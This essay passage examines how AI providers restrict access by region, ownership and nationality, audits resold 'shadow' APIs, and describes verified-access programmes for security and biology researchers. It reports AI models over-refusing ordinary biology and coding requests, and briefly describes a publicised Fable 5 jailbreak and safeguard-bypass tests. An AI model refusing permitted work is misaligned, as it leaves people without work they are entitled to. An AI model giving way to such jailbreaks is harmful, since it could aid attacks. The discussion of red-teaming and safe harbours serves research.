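Bao and colleagues describe use in restricted countries as "7.7% higher", by which they mean 7.7 percentage points. For their regressions, they coded each preprint as 1 if the classifier flagged it and 0 if it didn't, so the result is the difference between two shares. In biology and medicine the gap was 7.5 to 7.9 points, depending on which authors' location they used to assign a preprint to a country. A relative gap of 7.7% would have been less than one point. On arXiv the gap was only 2.2 to 2.8 points, so the 7.7-point figure describes only part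 of the data.

The gap took a while to appear. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major rival, biologists in closed countries used it about as much as those in open countries. On arXiv, use was 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points lower in closed countries, and two of the three estimates were statistically significant. Most of this difference is probably classifier error, so it is weak evidence that the closure worked at first. Before ChatGPT existed, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.5% of arXiv preprints from open countries and 2.8% from closed ones.

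The meaning of the later gap is less clear. More than 80% of the preprints from closed countries came from China, and nearly all the rest from Russia and Iran, so the study mostly compares Chinese scientists with everyone else. Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more than others because they have to publish in English, which many of them find hard to write. If so, the closure could have cut their use substantially and still left it above the level in Britain or the United States.

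The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the closed countries. The comparison helps, but it assumes that scientists in countries such as South Korea and China were equally keen to use AI, and pressure to publish differs between countries. A better test would follow scientists in the same country before and after it gained access. OpenAI added Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Vietnam during 2023, but very few of the preprints came from those countries.

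The classifier also detects ChatGPT use only in abstracts, so it would have missed any American scientists who used ChatGPT to write code but not abstracts. And scientists may be better than most people at getting around a block.

The study is good evidence that the closure failed to keep scientists out, but weaker evidence that it made no difference. It also covers the use that is easiest to hide. A scientist can polish an abstract with one request, sent from a borrowed account or through one of the proxy services that appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. A company that needs millions of requests would find it harder to send them that way.

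### What buyers of resold access get

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of shadow APIs. To use one, a programmer only has to pay the reseller and change one line of code, replacing the provider's web address with the reseller's. The model name stays the same.

That line is visible when researchers publish their code, which is how the audit found the services. The team began with 2,113 papers with public code from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the same addresses and followed the new ones it found. In total, it found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of these papers' authors worked in places where providers restrict access, such as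 China.

Between September and December 2025, the team tested three of the services in depth. It sent the same questions to eight models through each service (24 combinations) and through the official APIs.

The worst results came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, it scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through each of the three services. One question concerned a woman in labour who is bleeding heavily and asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for her. In all three runs, the official model correctly answered that the hospital should treat her and transfer her after a written request, while all three services got it wrong every time. On a legal test, Gemini scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the services than through Google.

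Other models held up better. One service lost an average of only 2.6 points on mathematics and science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was usually close to the official version. A buyer who tried a few questions could easily see nothing wrong and keep using the service.

The team also checked whether the services were selling the models they advertised. It sent each one a fixed set of prompts and compared the style of the answers with that of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.8%) failed. In tests on models whose identity the team knew, the method wrongly failed 3% of the correctly labelled ones, so error is unlikely to account for more than one or two of the 11 failures.

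In two cases, answers sold as GPT-5 looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that anyone can run cheaply. One of those services charged OpenAI's full price. But in four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. Those buyers may have got a better model than they paid for, although a scientist would still have reported results for the wrong model.

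Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services, despite its medical score. The researchers suspect that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. The three scores were almost identical, so the services might also have shared a supplier, but the audit couldn't establish the cause.

Resold models weren't consistently more dangerous than the official ones. The team used four known techniques for getting round safeguards and scored how harmful each answer was. With one technique, Gemini scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. With another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through OpenAI. On a second set of harmful requests, the scores were 0.05 and 0.01, so the differences were between tiny scores in both cases. The greater problem is for safety research, because a scientist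 who tests "GPT-5" through a reseller may publish findings about some other model.

The detailed tests cover three popular services over a few months, and resellers can change suppliers quickly. The 14 services that the team didn't test in depth could be better or worse. The search started from academic papers, so it would also have missed services that mainly sell to businesses or hobbyists.

Closed regions are only one reason the market exists. Zhang and colleagues also name high prices and payment barriers, and some services offer discounts. All three of the tested services also sold DeepSeek's models, which come from China, so getting around an American closure can't be their whole appeal. If every provider opened every country, students who couldn't afford the official price would still look for a cheaper one. Higher prices didn't go with better answers across the 24 combinations, so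 paying a reseller more wouldn't have protected students from poor answers.

### What honest users risk

Suppose a doctoral student in Tehran wants to use an American model to sort her interviews with cancer patients. She can't open an account, so she pays a reseller. Her program sends the interviews to the reseller's computer, which can pass them to the model she requested, using the reseller's own key, or to a cheaper one. Either way, the answer comes back under the name of the model she requested. If a worse model produced it, some patients may be in the wrong groups, and she may not notice.

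She probably doesn't know who runs the service. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no transparent identity operated 15 of the 17, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the team finished its paper. If her service shut down or the provider banned it, she could lose her prepaid credit with nobody to ask for a refund. After a ban, she would also have no account of her own from which to appeal.

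Whoever runs the reseller's computer can also read and keep the interviews. Shadow APIs often have no privacy policy to limit this. The audit tested the models, not how operators handle the data, so nobody knows how often operators misuse it. If they did, much of the harm would fall on her patients, who had no say in the matter.

This pushes honest users onto a less safe tool than the one they were refused, and makes them harder for the provider to protect. OpenAI or Anthropic sees a single account that mixes her interviews with other people's requests, possibly including a distiller's. A bank has the same problem when a transfer firm uses a personal account, because it can't see who the firm's customers are.

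She has safer options. An open-weight model on the university's own machines would keep the interviews private, and a Chinese company might sell her access openly. Either would do for many tasks, and people who still choose a reseller for those tasks are taking an avoidable risk. Neither option helps researchers who need a particular model because they are studying it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that co-authors in supported countries could run the official queries for them. They also recommend cheaper academic access and a way for users to check that an endpoint really serves the model it claims to. Relying on co-authors would not require any provider to change its list of supported countries, although a provider's terms might still limit what the co-author can pass on.

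### The case for keeping regions closed

The legal argument is the strongest where it applies. If sanctions forbid a company from serving Iran, the company can't serve the student even if it thinks her loss outweighs the risk of misuse. Anyone who objects has to persuade the US government to grant an exception.

A closure also makes misuse harder, even if it doesn't keep all misusers out. Shadow APIs have the same faults for misusers as they do for students. A hacker who pays for GPT-5 and gets a small open-weight model has lost money and gained very little. A developer that wants to distil Claude has to check that the answers come from Claude, or it may train on a competitor's cheap substitute.

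The difference is greatest for large-scale use. Suppose a company in a closed country runs a public app with a million users, who each make ten requests a day. If each account lasted for about 670 exchanges, as in February's distillation campaigns, the app would use up nearly 15,000 accounts a day. At $5 each, they would cost about $75,000 a day, on top of the price of the model. The app would also stop working whenever the supply of accounts ran short. Few businesses would build a product on accounts bought this way, and a bank or hospital that needs a contract and an invoice couldn't.

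Some large companies have still gained access, if Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude. Closing a region seems to stop ordinary companies there from using a model openly at scale, but a rich and determined company can still buy access. That may be enough to slow a model's spread among an army's suppliers, for example, though no one has measured whether it does.

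Providers also have fewer ways to respond to misuse in some of these countries. When OpenAI finds a Canadian who seems to be planning an attack, it can call the Canadian police. It could not be as confident about giving a Russian user's conversations to the Russian police, who might use them against a dissident. If a provider can't safely report dangerous users and can't easily check who its users are, blocking the whole country is more reasonable than it would be for Canada.

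These arguments are much stronger for some places than for others. Providers have repeatedly caught Chinese companies and state agencies misusing their models, and everyone else in China has many local alternatives. Blocking access there therefore prevents more harm and hurts the average honest user less. Anthropic has made no comparable public case about Yemen, where blocking access would probably improve security only a little and people have fewer local alternatives. OpenAI and Google both serve Yemen, so people there whom Anthropic turns away can still sign up with one of them.

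## Exclusion by ownership and nationality

Country lists exclude people by location. In September 2025, Anthropic also began refusing companies because of who owned them, even in countries it serves. In 2026, the US government ordered it to block all foreigners from using two of its models, and Russians living abroad reported losing their accounts after showing their passports.

### The 50% ownership rule

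A Chinese company that couldn't open a Claude account from Shanghai could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and open one there. Anthropic tried to stop this on 4 September 2025. Its new rule excludes any organisation that is controlled, through its ownership, from a place Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the organisation operates. That includes firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms that could be affected.

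Anthropic's main reason, which it also gives for closing regions, was that a government such as China's can compel a firm to cooperate. This argument applies even if everyone at the firm is honest. Suppose a Singapore subsidiary uses Claude to write delivery software for supermarkets, and the authorities order its parent in Beijing to supply the same software to the army. FATF wanted banks to judge customers case by case, but here even a spotless record as a customer wouldn't show whether the subsidiary's parent would obey.

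Concerns about military use and distillation apply much more to some of these firms than to others. A Chinese-owned hotel chain in Portugal is unlikely to train a rival model. Anthropic also objected that Chinese-controlled firms could use Claude to compete with technology companies from the United States and its allies. That objection has little to do with misuse, and Anthropic is one of the companies that would benefit from excluding them.

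A 50% ownership threshold can be hard to apply. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 70% of a German firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives 42%, which is under the threshold. But the Beijing company can outvote the other shareholders at each step, so it controls the German firm. Anthropic would probably exclude the firm under the rule's broader wording about control.

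### What the policy covers now

The current text took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it excludes organisations registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, and those majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. The September 2025 announcement applied its 50% threshold only to ownership by companies, so the newer wording makes it clearer that individual owners count too.

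Some Russian media reported this as a new ban. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found no difference between the May and November lists of supported countries. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) gives another motive, reporting that before its stock market listing, Anthropic wanted to eliminate revenue from customers who break the regional rules.

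Meduza adds that the rules cover employees of a company registered in an unsupported region, even if they work elsewhere. According to Kommersant, the employees' citizenship makes no difference, and the rules also apply to access through cloud platforms and resellers. The hypothetical cases below show who would be eligible.

| Invented customer | Eligible for Claude? |
|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Beijing company | No |
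| Dutch start-up in which a Shanghai fund holds 30%, without control | Yes |
| French engineer in Paris who works for a company registered in Moscow | No |
| Russian engineer in Paris who works for a French company | Yes |
| Berlin company owned by a Russian emigrant who lives there | Unclear |

The cases of the two engineers show that the written rule depends on a person's employer, not their nationality. The emigrant's case is unclear because EconoTimes describes owners who are in an unsupported region, while Meduza describes owners who are from one. She would keep her account under the first reading and could lose it under the second.

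The rule doesn't single out any trade, unlike the banks' decisions to drop money transfer firms as a class. Anthropic says its Usage Policy concerns how people use its products and doesn't categorically exclude any industry.

### How companies got round the rule

Ten months after Anthropic announced the rule, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Chinese companies, including ByteDance and the financial technology company Ant Group, were still using Claude. Their methods included overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs. Anthropic responded by stepping up its detection. The reports suggest that the rule failed to keep out some of its most obvious targets, but they don't show how many other companies gave up.

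AI providers cannot easily tell who owns a business customer, because its email address, payment card and location do not show who holds its shares. Banks must by law find out who ultimately owns their business customers, and Anthropic could demand the same documents. But a three-person design studio in Lisbon would then have to provide them too, and a well-funded front company could submit convincing forgeries. Requiring the documents only from customers that spend heavily would spare most small firms and still cover the accounts that matter most for large-scale use.

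OpenAI has given intermediaries more of the enforcement work. EconoTimes reports that from 20 November 2026, outside services that give users direct access to OpenAI's models need approval, and must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. An intermediary may know its customers better than OpenAI does, as a respondent bank knows its depositors better than the correspondent bank does. But it also earns money from those customers, which gives it a reason not to scrutinize them too closely.

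### Accounts closed after a passport check

At the start of October 2026, users in Russia began reporting a wave of bans on Claude accounts. One user was an e-commerce executive at Yandex, the Russian internet company, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Another had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic doesn't serve Russia, so the bans were consistent with its published rules.

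The complaints later in the month came from people in countries where Claude is available. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who used a paid account for work and personal projects. Anthropic asked him to verify his identity through Persona, an outside company that checks a photo of an identity document against a scan of the user's face. He uploaded his Russian passport and immediately lost his account, two days after Anthropic had charged him for his subscription.

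Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One of them published an email in which Anthropic's security team said that its systems had found "a large number of signals" of a policy violation and that staff had reviewed them. The email didn't specify the violation. Another user could still export his data after the ban, but his appeal failed.

Anthropic's published policy doesn't mention nationality or citizenship. The company hadn't commented on the complaints when Meduza published its article on 29 October. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified that nationality alone caused the bans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that, as of 12 November, Anthropic hadn't said how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed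 as a result.

Some Chinese passport holders passed the check and kept using Claude. One passed but later lost access, and another passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. If Anthropic were banning everyone with a passport from an unsupported country, none of them would have passed. It may have treated Russian passports differently, or its reviewers may have been inconsistent.

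Anthropic may also have used passports as evidence of where people lived. Meduza reports that the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere, and the man in New Zealand had neither permanent residence nor citizenship there. A system that assumed people live in the country that issued their passport, unless they had a permit from another one, would produce bans like his without any rule against Russians, even though he was entitled to his account.

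A third possibility is that Anthropic already suspected the users before it checked their identity. EconoTimes says an identity check can follow access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale. A Russian in Tbilisi who opened Claude while visiting her parents in Moscow might trigger a check, and her passport would seem to confirm that she lived in Russia. People who passed had less reason to post about it, so the complaints can't show what share of Russian passport holders Anthropic banned. Anthropic could settle whether the passport itself led to bans by comparing how often it closes the accounts of Russian and other passport holders who connect from the same places and pay in the same ways.

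### The American order of June 2026

The clearest case of exclusion by nationality came from the US government. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls.

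Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only a limited group of customers could use it. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its other models available. Access returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

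The government cited national security, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Stanciuc reports that a well-known figure had published one for Fable 5 on X two days before the order. Fable's safeguards were supposed to stop people from using it to attack computer systems, so a reliable jailbreak could have been dangerous.

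Anthropic said the evidence it had seen was much less alarming. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company and outside testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

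Anthropic also argued that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It said that if one narrow weakness were enough reason to withdraw a model, companies would have to stop releasing new ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping its best model on sale, and its account is hard to check without the government's evidence. The model's quick return fits Anthropic's view that the danger was small, but Anthropic could also have fixed a weakness in the meantime. The two sides were already on bad terms. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous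 weapons. The order's lack of detailed reasons makes it harder to dispel the suspicion that the government was retaliating, though the earlier dispute doesn't show that it was.

Nationality was a poor match for the reported danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a French one, and the order would have left the American with access while cutting off a Canadian hospital. The order made more sense as a defence against foreign armies and spies. The government may also have excluded people by nationality because it used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can receive and weren't designed to recall a faulty product.

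### Why Americans lost access too

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no practical way to tell Americans from everyone else that evening. A payment card or internet address can suggest where someone lives, but a German engineer in Seattle may have an American card and an American internet address.

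The difficulty is greater for business customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig for companies affected by the order, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. It warns customers about "deemed exports", since American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it.

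The lawyers advised companies to work out which staff and offices had access, and whether any foreign nationals could reach the models directly or through another system. Companies also had to look for software that switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model. They might then have to disable those connections or send the requests to another model, and record when they did so.

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 300 of them foreign nationals, and its sales software sends everyone's requests to Fable through one API key. Anthropic sees only the company's key, so it can't tell which employee sent a request. The company could collect everyone's citizenship and build a check into the software, or it could turn Fable off for all 5,000. If another model does nearly as well, turning Fable off is cheaper, but 4,700 Americans would lose access because of an order that didn't apply to them.

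Merchants Bank made a similar choice when it closed all its Somali clients' accounts after its regulator demanded better controls. In both cases, an organisation that couldn't sort its customers well enough stopped serving all of them.

The bank regulator denied wanting Merchants to drop a whole category of customers, whereas the Commerce Department chose the category itself. Most banks earned little from the transfer firms, but Anthropic had to withdraw its newest flagship model, so it objected publicly and had a strong reason to get the order lifted quickly. The shutdown also hurt American companies, which had more influence in Washington than the Somali families who depended on Merchants. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, fewer powerful customers would have complained, and the order might have lasted longer.

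### How much a passport reveals

Providers, like insurers and banks, judge people partly by what others like them have done. Even a classifier that flags suspicious messages relies on how often similar messages came from misusers in the past. So the fact that nationality is a generalisation isn't enough reason to object to using it. It also matters how accurate the generalisation is and whether providers could reasonably get better evidence.

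Suppose 1,000 people with Russian passports use Claude through internet addresses in Georgia. Of these, 700 live in Russia and use a VPN, and 300 live in Georgia. Anthropic could ban all of them, or let them prove they live in Georgia with a residence permit, a lease or a local payslip. Suppose 90% of the people living in Georgia can prove it, and 5% of those living in Russia get through with a false document.

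| Invented outcome | Ban every Russian passport holder | Allow proof of residence |
|---|---|---|
| People in Russia who lose access | 700 | 665 |
| People in Georgia who lose access | 300 | 30 |
| Bans that are correct under the rules | 70% | 96% |

Letting people submit proof of eligibility saves the accounts of 270 eligible people but also lets 35 ineligible people stay. Whether this is better than refusing proof depends on what those 35 would do with access, and most people who use Claude from Moscow aren't planning an attack.

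A passport is even weaker evidence of misuse than it is of residence. Suppose one in 100 of the people in Russia and one in 1,000 of those in Georgia are misusers. The whole group of 1,000 then contains about seven misusers. If a ban costs each harmless person $500, as in the earlier fraud calculation, and prevents half the harm a misuser would do, banning the whole group is worthwhile only if the average misuser would do more than about $136,000 of damage. Ordinary fraud would do far less. Help with a biological weapon could lead to that much damage, but this is true whatever the user's nationality, and a provider worried about weapons would do better to look for people asking about them.

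The ownership rule is easier to defend than a rule based on nationality, because the provider has no better evidence to use. Anthropic can't tell from a subsidiary's behaviour whether its parent will one day receive an order from Beijing. A Russian working in New Zealand, however, is mostly beyond the reach of the Russian authorities, although they might put pressure on his relatives, and a provider can check his conduct, employer and address.

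### Who pays for the generalisation

Besides accuracy, it matters who bears the burden. A bank can spread the cost of fraud by charging all its customers slightly more, but a ban on one nationality falls entirely on people who mostly did nothing wrong, and the same people are likely to be affected each time. A Russian emigrant may already have trouble opening a bank account or receiving money from home. Some emigrants left because they opposed the government whose conduct now puts them under suspicion.

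Some grounds for exclusion are easier to change than others. An engineer can leave a Chinese-owned employer, though that is a lot to ask for access to a chatbot, and a company can sometimes change its ownership by selling a stake. Changing citizenship usually takes years and may be impossible. People can avoid a ban based on behaviour by changing what they do, but this doesn't help someone excluded because of their nationality.

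The case for a group rule is stronger when the possible harm is very large and there is no time to judge individuals. If the government had shown that foreign hackers were using Fable to break into power stations, shutting out all foreigners for a few days could have been justified, even though nearly all of them were harmless. That justification would weaken as time passed, because the government and Anthropic could set up individual checks or fix the fault.

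Individual checks have drawbacks too. To show that he lives in New Zealand, the banned user would have to send an outside company images of his face, his passport and perhaps his visa. Tech Times UK says Persona holds the images and Anthropic can see the records when it reviews an appeal. Somebody who fled Russia might reasonably worry about a leak. Still, offering the check lets users decide for themselves whether access is worth that risk, a choice they don't have when a provider excludes them by nationality.

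An identity check should let eligible users prove their eligibility as well as identify ineligible ones. Users told EconoTimes that when Claude asked for a second document, they couldn't change the document type they had selected, and that support pages kept redirecting them. An eligible person in this situation may have a valid residence permit but no way to submit it. Anthropic could fix much of this by asking for proof of residence before closing an account and telling the user if location is the reason.

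### Where the law forbids it

Legal protection against nationality discrimination by AI providers depends heavily on the country. New Zealand's Human Rights Act 1993 forbids businesses that serve the public from refusing someone because of nationality or citizenship. If Anthropic banned the man in New Zealand only because he is Russian, he may have a claim. If it mistakenly concluded that he lived in Russia, his claim is less certain. He might also struggle to enforce a decision against a company based in San Francisco.

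Britain's Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race. A business that refuses customers because of their nationality can't defend the refusal by showing that its generalisation about that nationality is accurate or that individual checks are expensive. The act does allow proportionate measures to protect national security. A rule about residence or ownership that mainly affects one nationality is easier to defend, because the provider only has to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

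European Union law gives Russians less protection. The EU's racial equality directive covers goods and services but excludes different treatment based on nationality, and the EU treaties' ban on nationality discrimination mainly protects citizens of member states. National laws may give more protection.

In the United States, California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses from discriminating by citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it. The act could help a Russian student in Berkeley but probably not a user in Tbilisi. A federal statute from the years after the Civil War gives everyone in the country an equal right to make contracts, but federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it stops private businesses from refusing non-citizens. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce*, one of these courts allowed a bank to deny credit to an Indian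 citizen because he wasn't American.

Employers who followed the June order also had to avoid breaking American law, which restricts discrimination by citizenship in hiring and firing. Complying with export controls doesn't justify every check an employer might make. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents while trying to comply with those controls. A company that limited Fable to American citizens would have needed to base the limit on what the order required and avoid turning it into a preference for American staff.

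A provider that excludes a nationality has a much better legal defence if a binding government order required it to than if it chose to. Anyone objecting to the June order would have had to challenge the government, and American courts usually give it wide latitude on national security and the treatment of foreigners. The Russian users, by contrast, would have to prove that Anthropic banned them for their nationality before they could argue that it had no right to, and its security team mentioned only "signals" in its email.

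## Verified access for security and biology researchers

A provider's safeguards can block security and biology researchers of any nationality, because their requests often look like preparations for an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with verified access, which lifts some restrictions for people they have vetted.

### Why the requests look alike

Suppose a hospital hires a tester to check whether a flaw in its patient database is serious. The hospital won't pay for an urgent repair until she shows that someone could break in, so she asks a model to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do that. An extortionist would ask for the same program, and nothing in the code shows whether the hospital agreed to the test.

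In biology, too, legitimate research can look like weapons work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A weapons maker can describe a project in the same terms, and a skilled one will know what a real vaccine project looks like.

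Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give such a person abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. An anonymous biologist, whose essay appears in Summarised Essays' *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), replies that every technology can do harm as well as good, so Anthropic should have to show that the balance is unusually bad for Fable 5. Anthropic's tests address only half of this, because they measure what a misuser might gain but not how much medical research slows down when the model refuses to help.

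### Researchers who were blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. When its classifier detected a biology question, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It later said the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months.

In August, Anthropic reported that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it had cut these switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. The change mainly helped students, doctors and patients reading lab results. Working biologists, who had the strongest reason to complain, gained the least because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. That month, it also offered scientists 10,000 free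 or discounted subscriptions, but limited biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models.

Security filters have also flagged ordinary programming requests. In April 2026, a programmer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The reply, quoted in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), was that the request appeared to violate the usage policy.

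Anthropic has since loosened these filters too. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5. It also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite the same. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1, unlike Fable 5, to search for vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the filters became.

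An internal OpenAI test gives the best indication of what an unverified professional loses. OpenAI's standard model completed 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the version for vetted users completed 95%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Some of the gap may exist because the vetted version is more capable, but a tester without approval could get almost none of this work done with the standard model.

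Neither company has said how many legitimate researchers it has blocked or banned. Most public complaints are about refusals and weaker answers, but one subscriber, already a verified security user, reported losing a whole OpenAI account in November.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began its first large access programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, in April 2026, when it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws to release to the public. It gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

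Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first group of roughly 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic then added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a partial list of the countries from the Financial Times. The list consists of eight European countries, including France and Germany, plus Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. All are friendly to the United States, and all but India are rich.

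Choosing partners by the size of a possible disaster is sensible when places are scarce, but it leaves out organisations such as a clinic in Kenya or a town's water company, which may have fewer staff to defend them. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools. The first 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of that number.

### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

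Most security teams now apply through a separate scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides it into three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
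| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent client reference or redacted report. It must also carry out background checks and use devices it controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

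Even after approval, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and warns that its filters may block some permitted work. A firm that wants to use its access to serve clients needs a second approval for each service.

Anthropic also watches approved users more closely. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and staff may review what the automated systems flag. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts stopped Anthropic from keeping their data. Some of them can now join under an exemption, and Anthropic is building a system that would let eligible customers store the data themselves.

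Under the programme's rules, an API customer that exceeds its user limit in either of the upper tiers loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit. A firm at its limit of 75 testers could therefore interrupt the work of all of them by adding one more through a clerical mistake.

### OpenAI's programme and access for biologists

OpenAI's security programme, first called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Individuals can apply as well as organisations. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals go through a government ID check and, since 1 September 2026, must log in with a physical security key. Members who don't comply return to ordinary access but keep ChatGPT.

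This protects against theft as well as fraud, because an account that can be used to write exploits is worth far more to a criminal than an ordinary one.

In August, OpenAI split Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a select group of Red customers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the extra checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which a large software company will find easier to show than a student will.

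Biologists have fewer ways to get verified access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement and request an application through their account representative. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Admitted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics (those with both helpful and harmful uses), but no answers on how to turn a pathogen into a weapon.

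Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, the programme had enrolled only its first participants, and only American organisations could use the model. Life science researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.1's successor. Anthropic hasn't given an enrolment figure for the programme to compare with the 200 in Glasswing.

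### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

Some researchers test the AI model itself. To find out whether a chatbot would help someone plan a bombing, they have to ask it, and the provider may ban them for asking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits. It also proposes a technical safe harbour, under which a company would guarantee not to close these testers' accounts as long as they follow its guidelines.

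Longpre and colleagues argued that bans discourage honest testers more than misusers, so criminals may know about weaknesses that nobody has reported. But a criminal can also claim to be testing. Longpre's group thought a company might need to review a researcher's exemption in advance, or at least after a suspension that seemed unfair.

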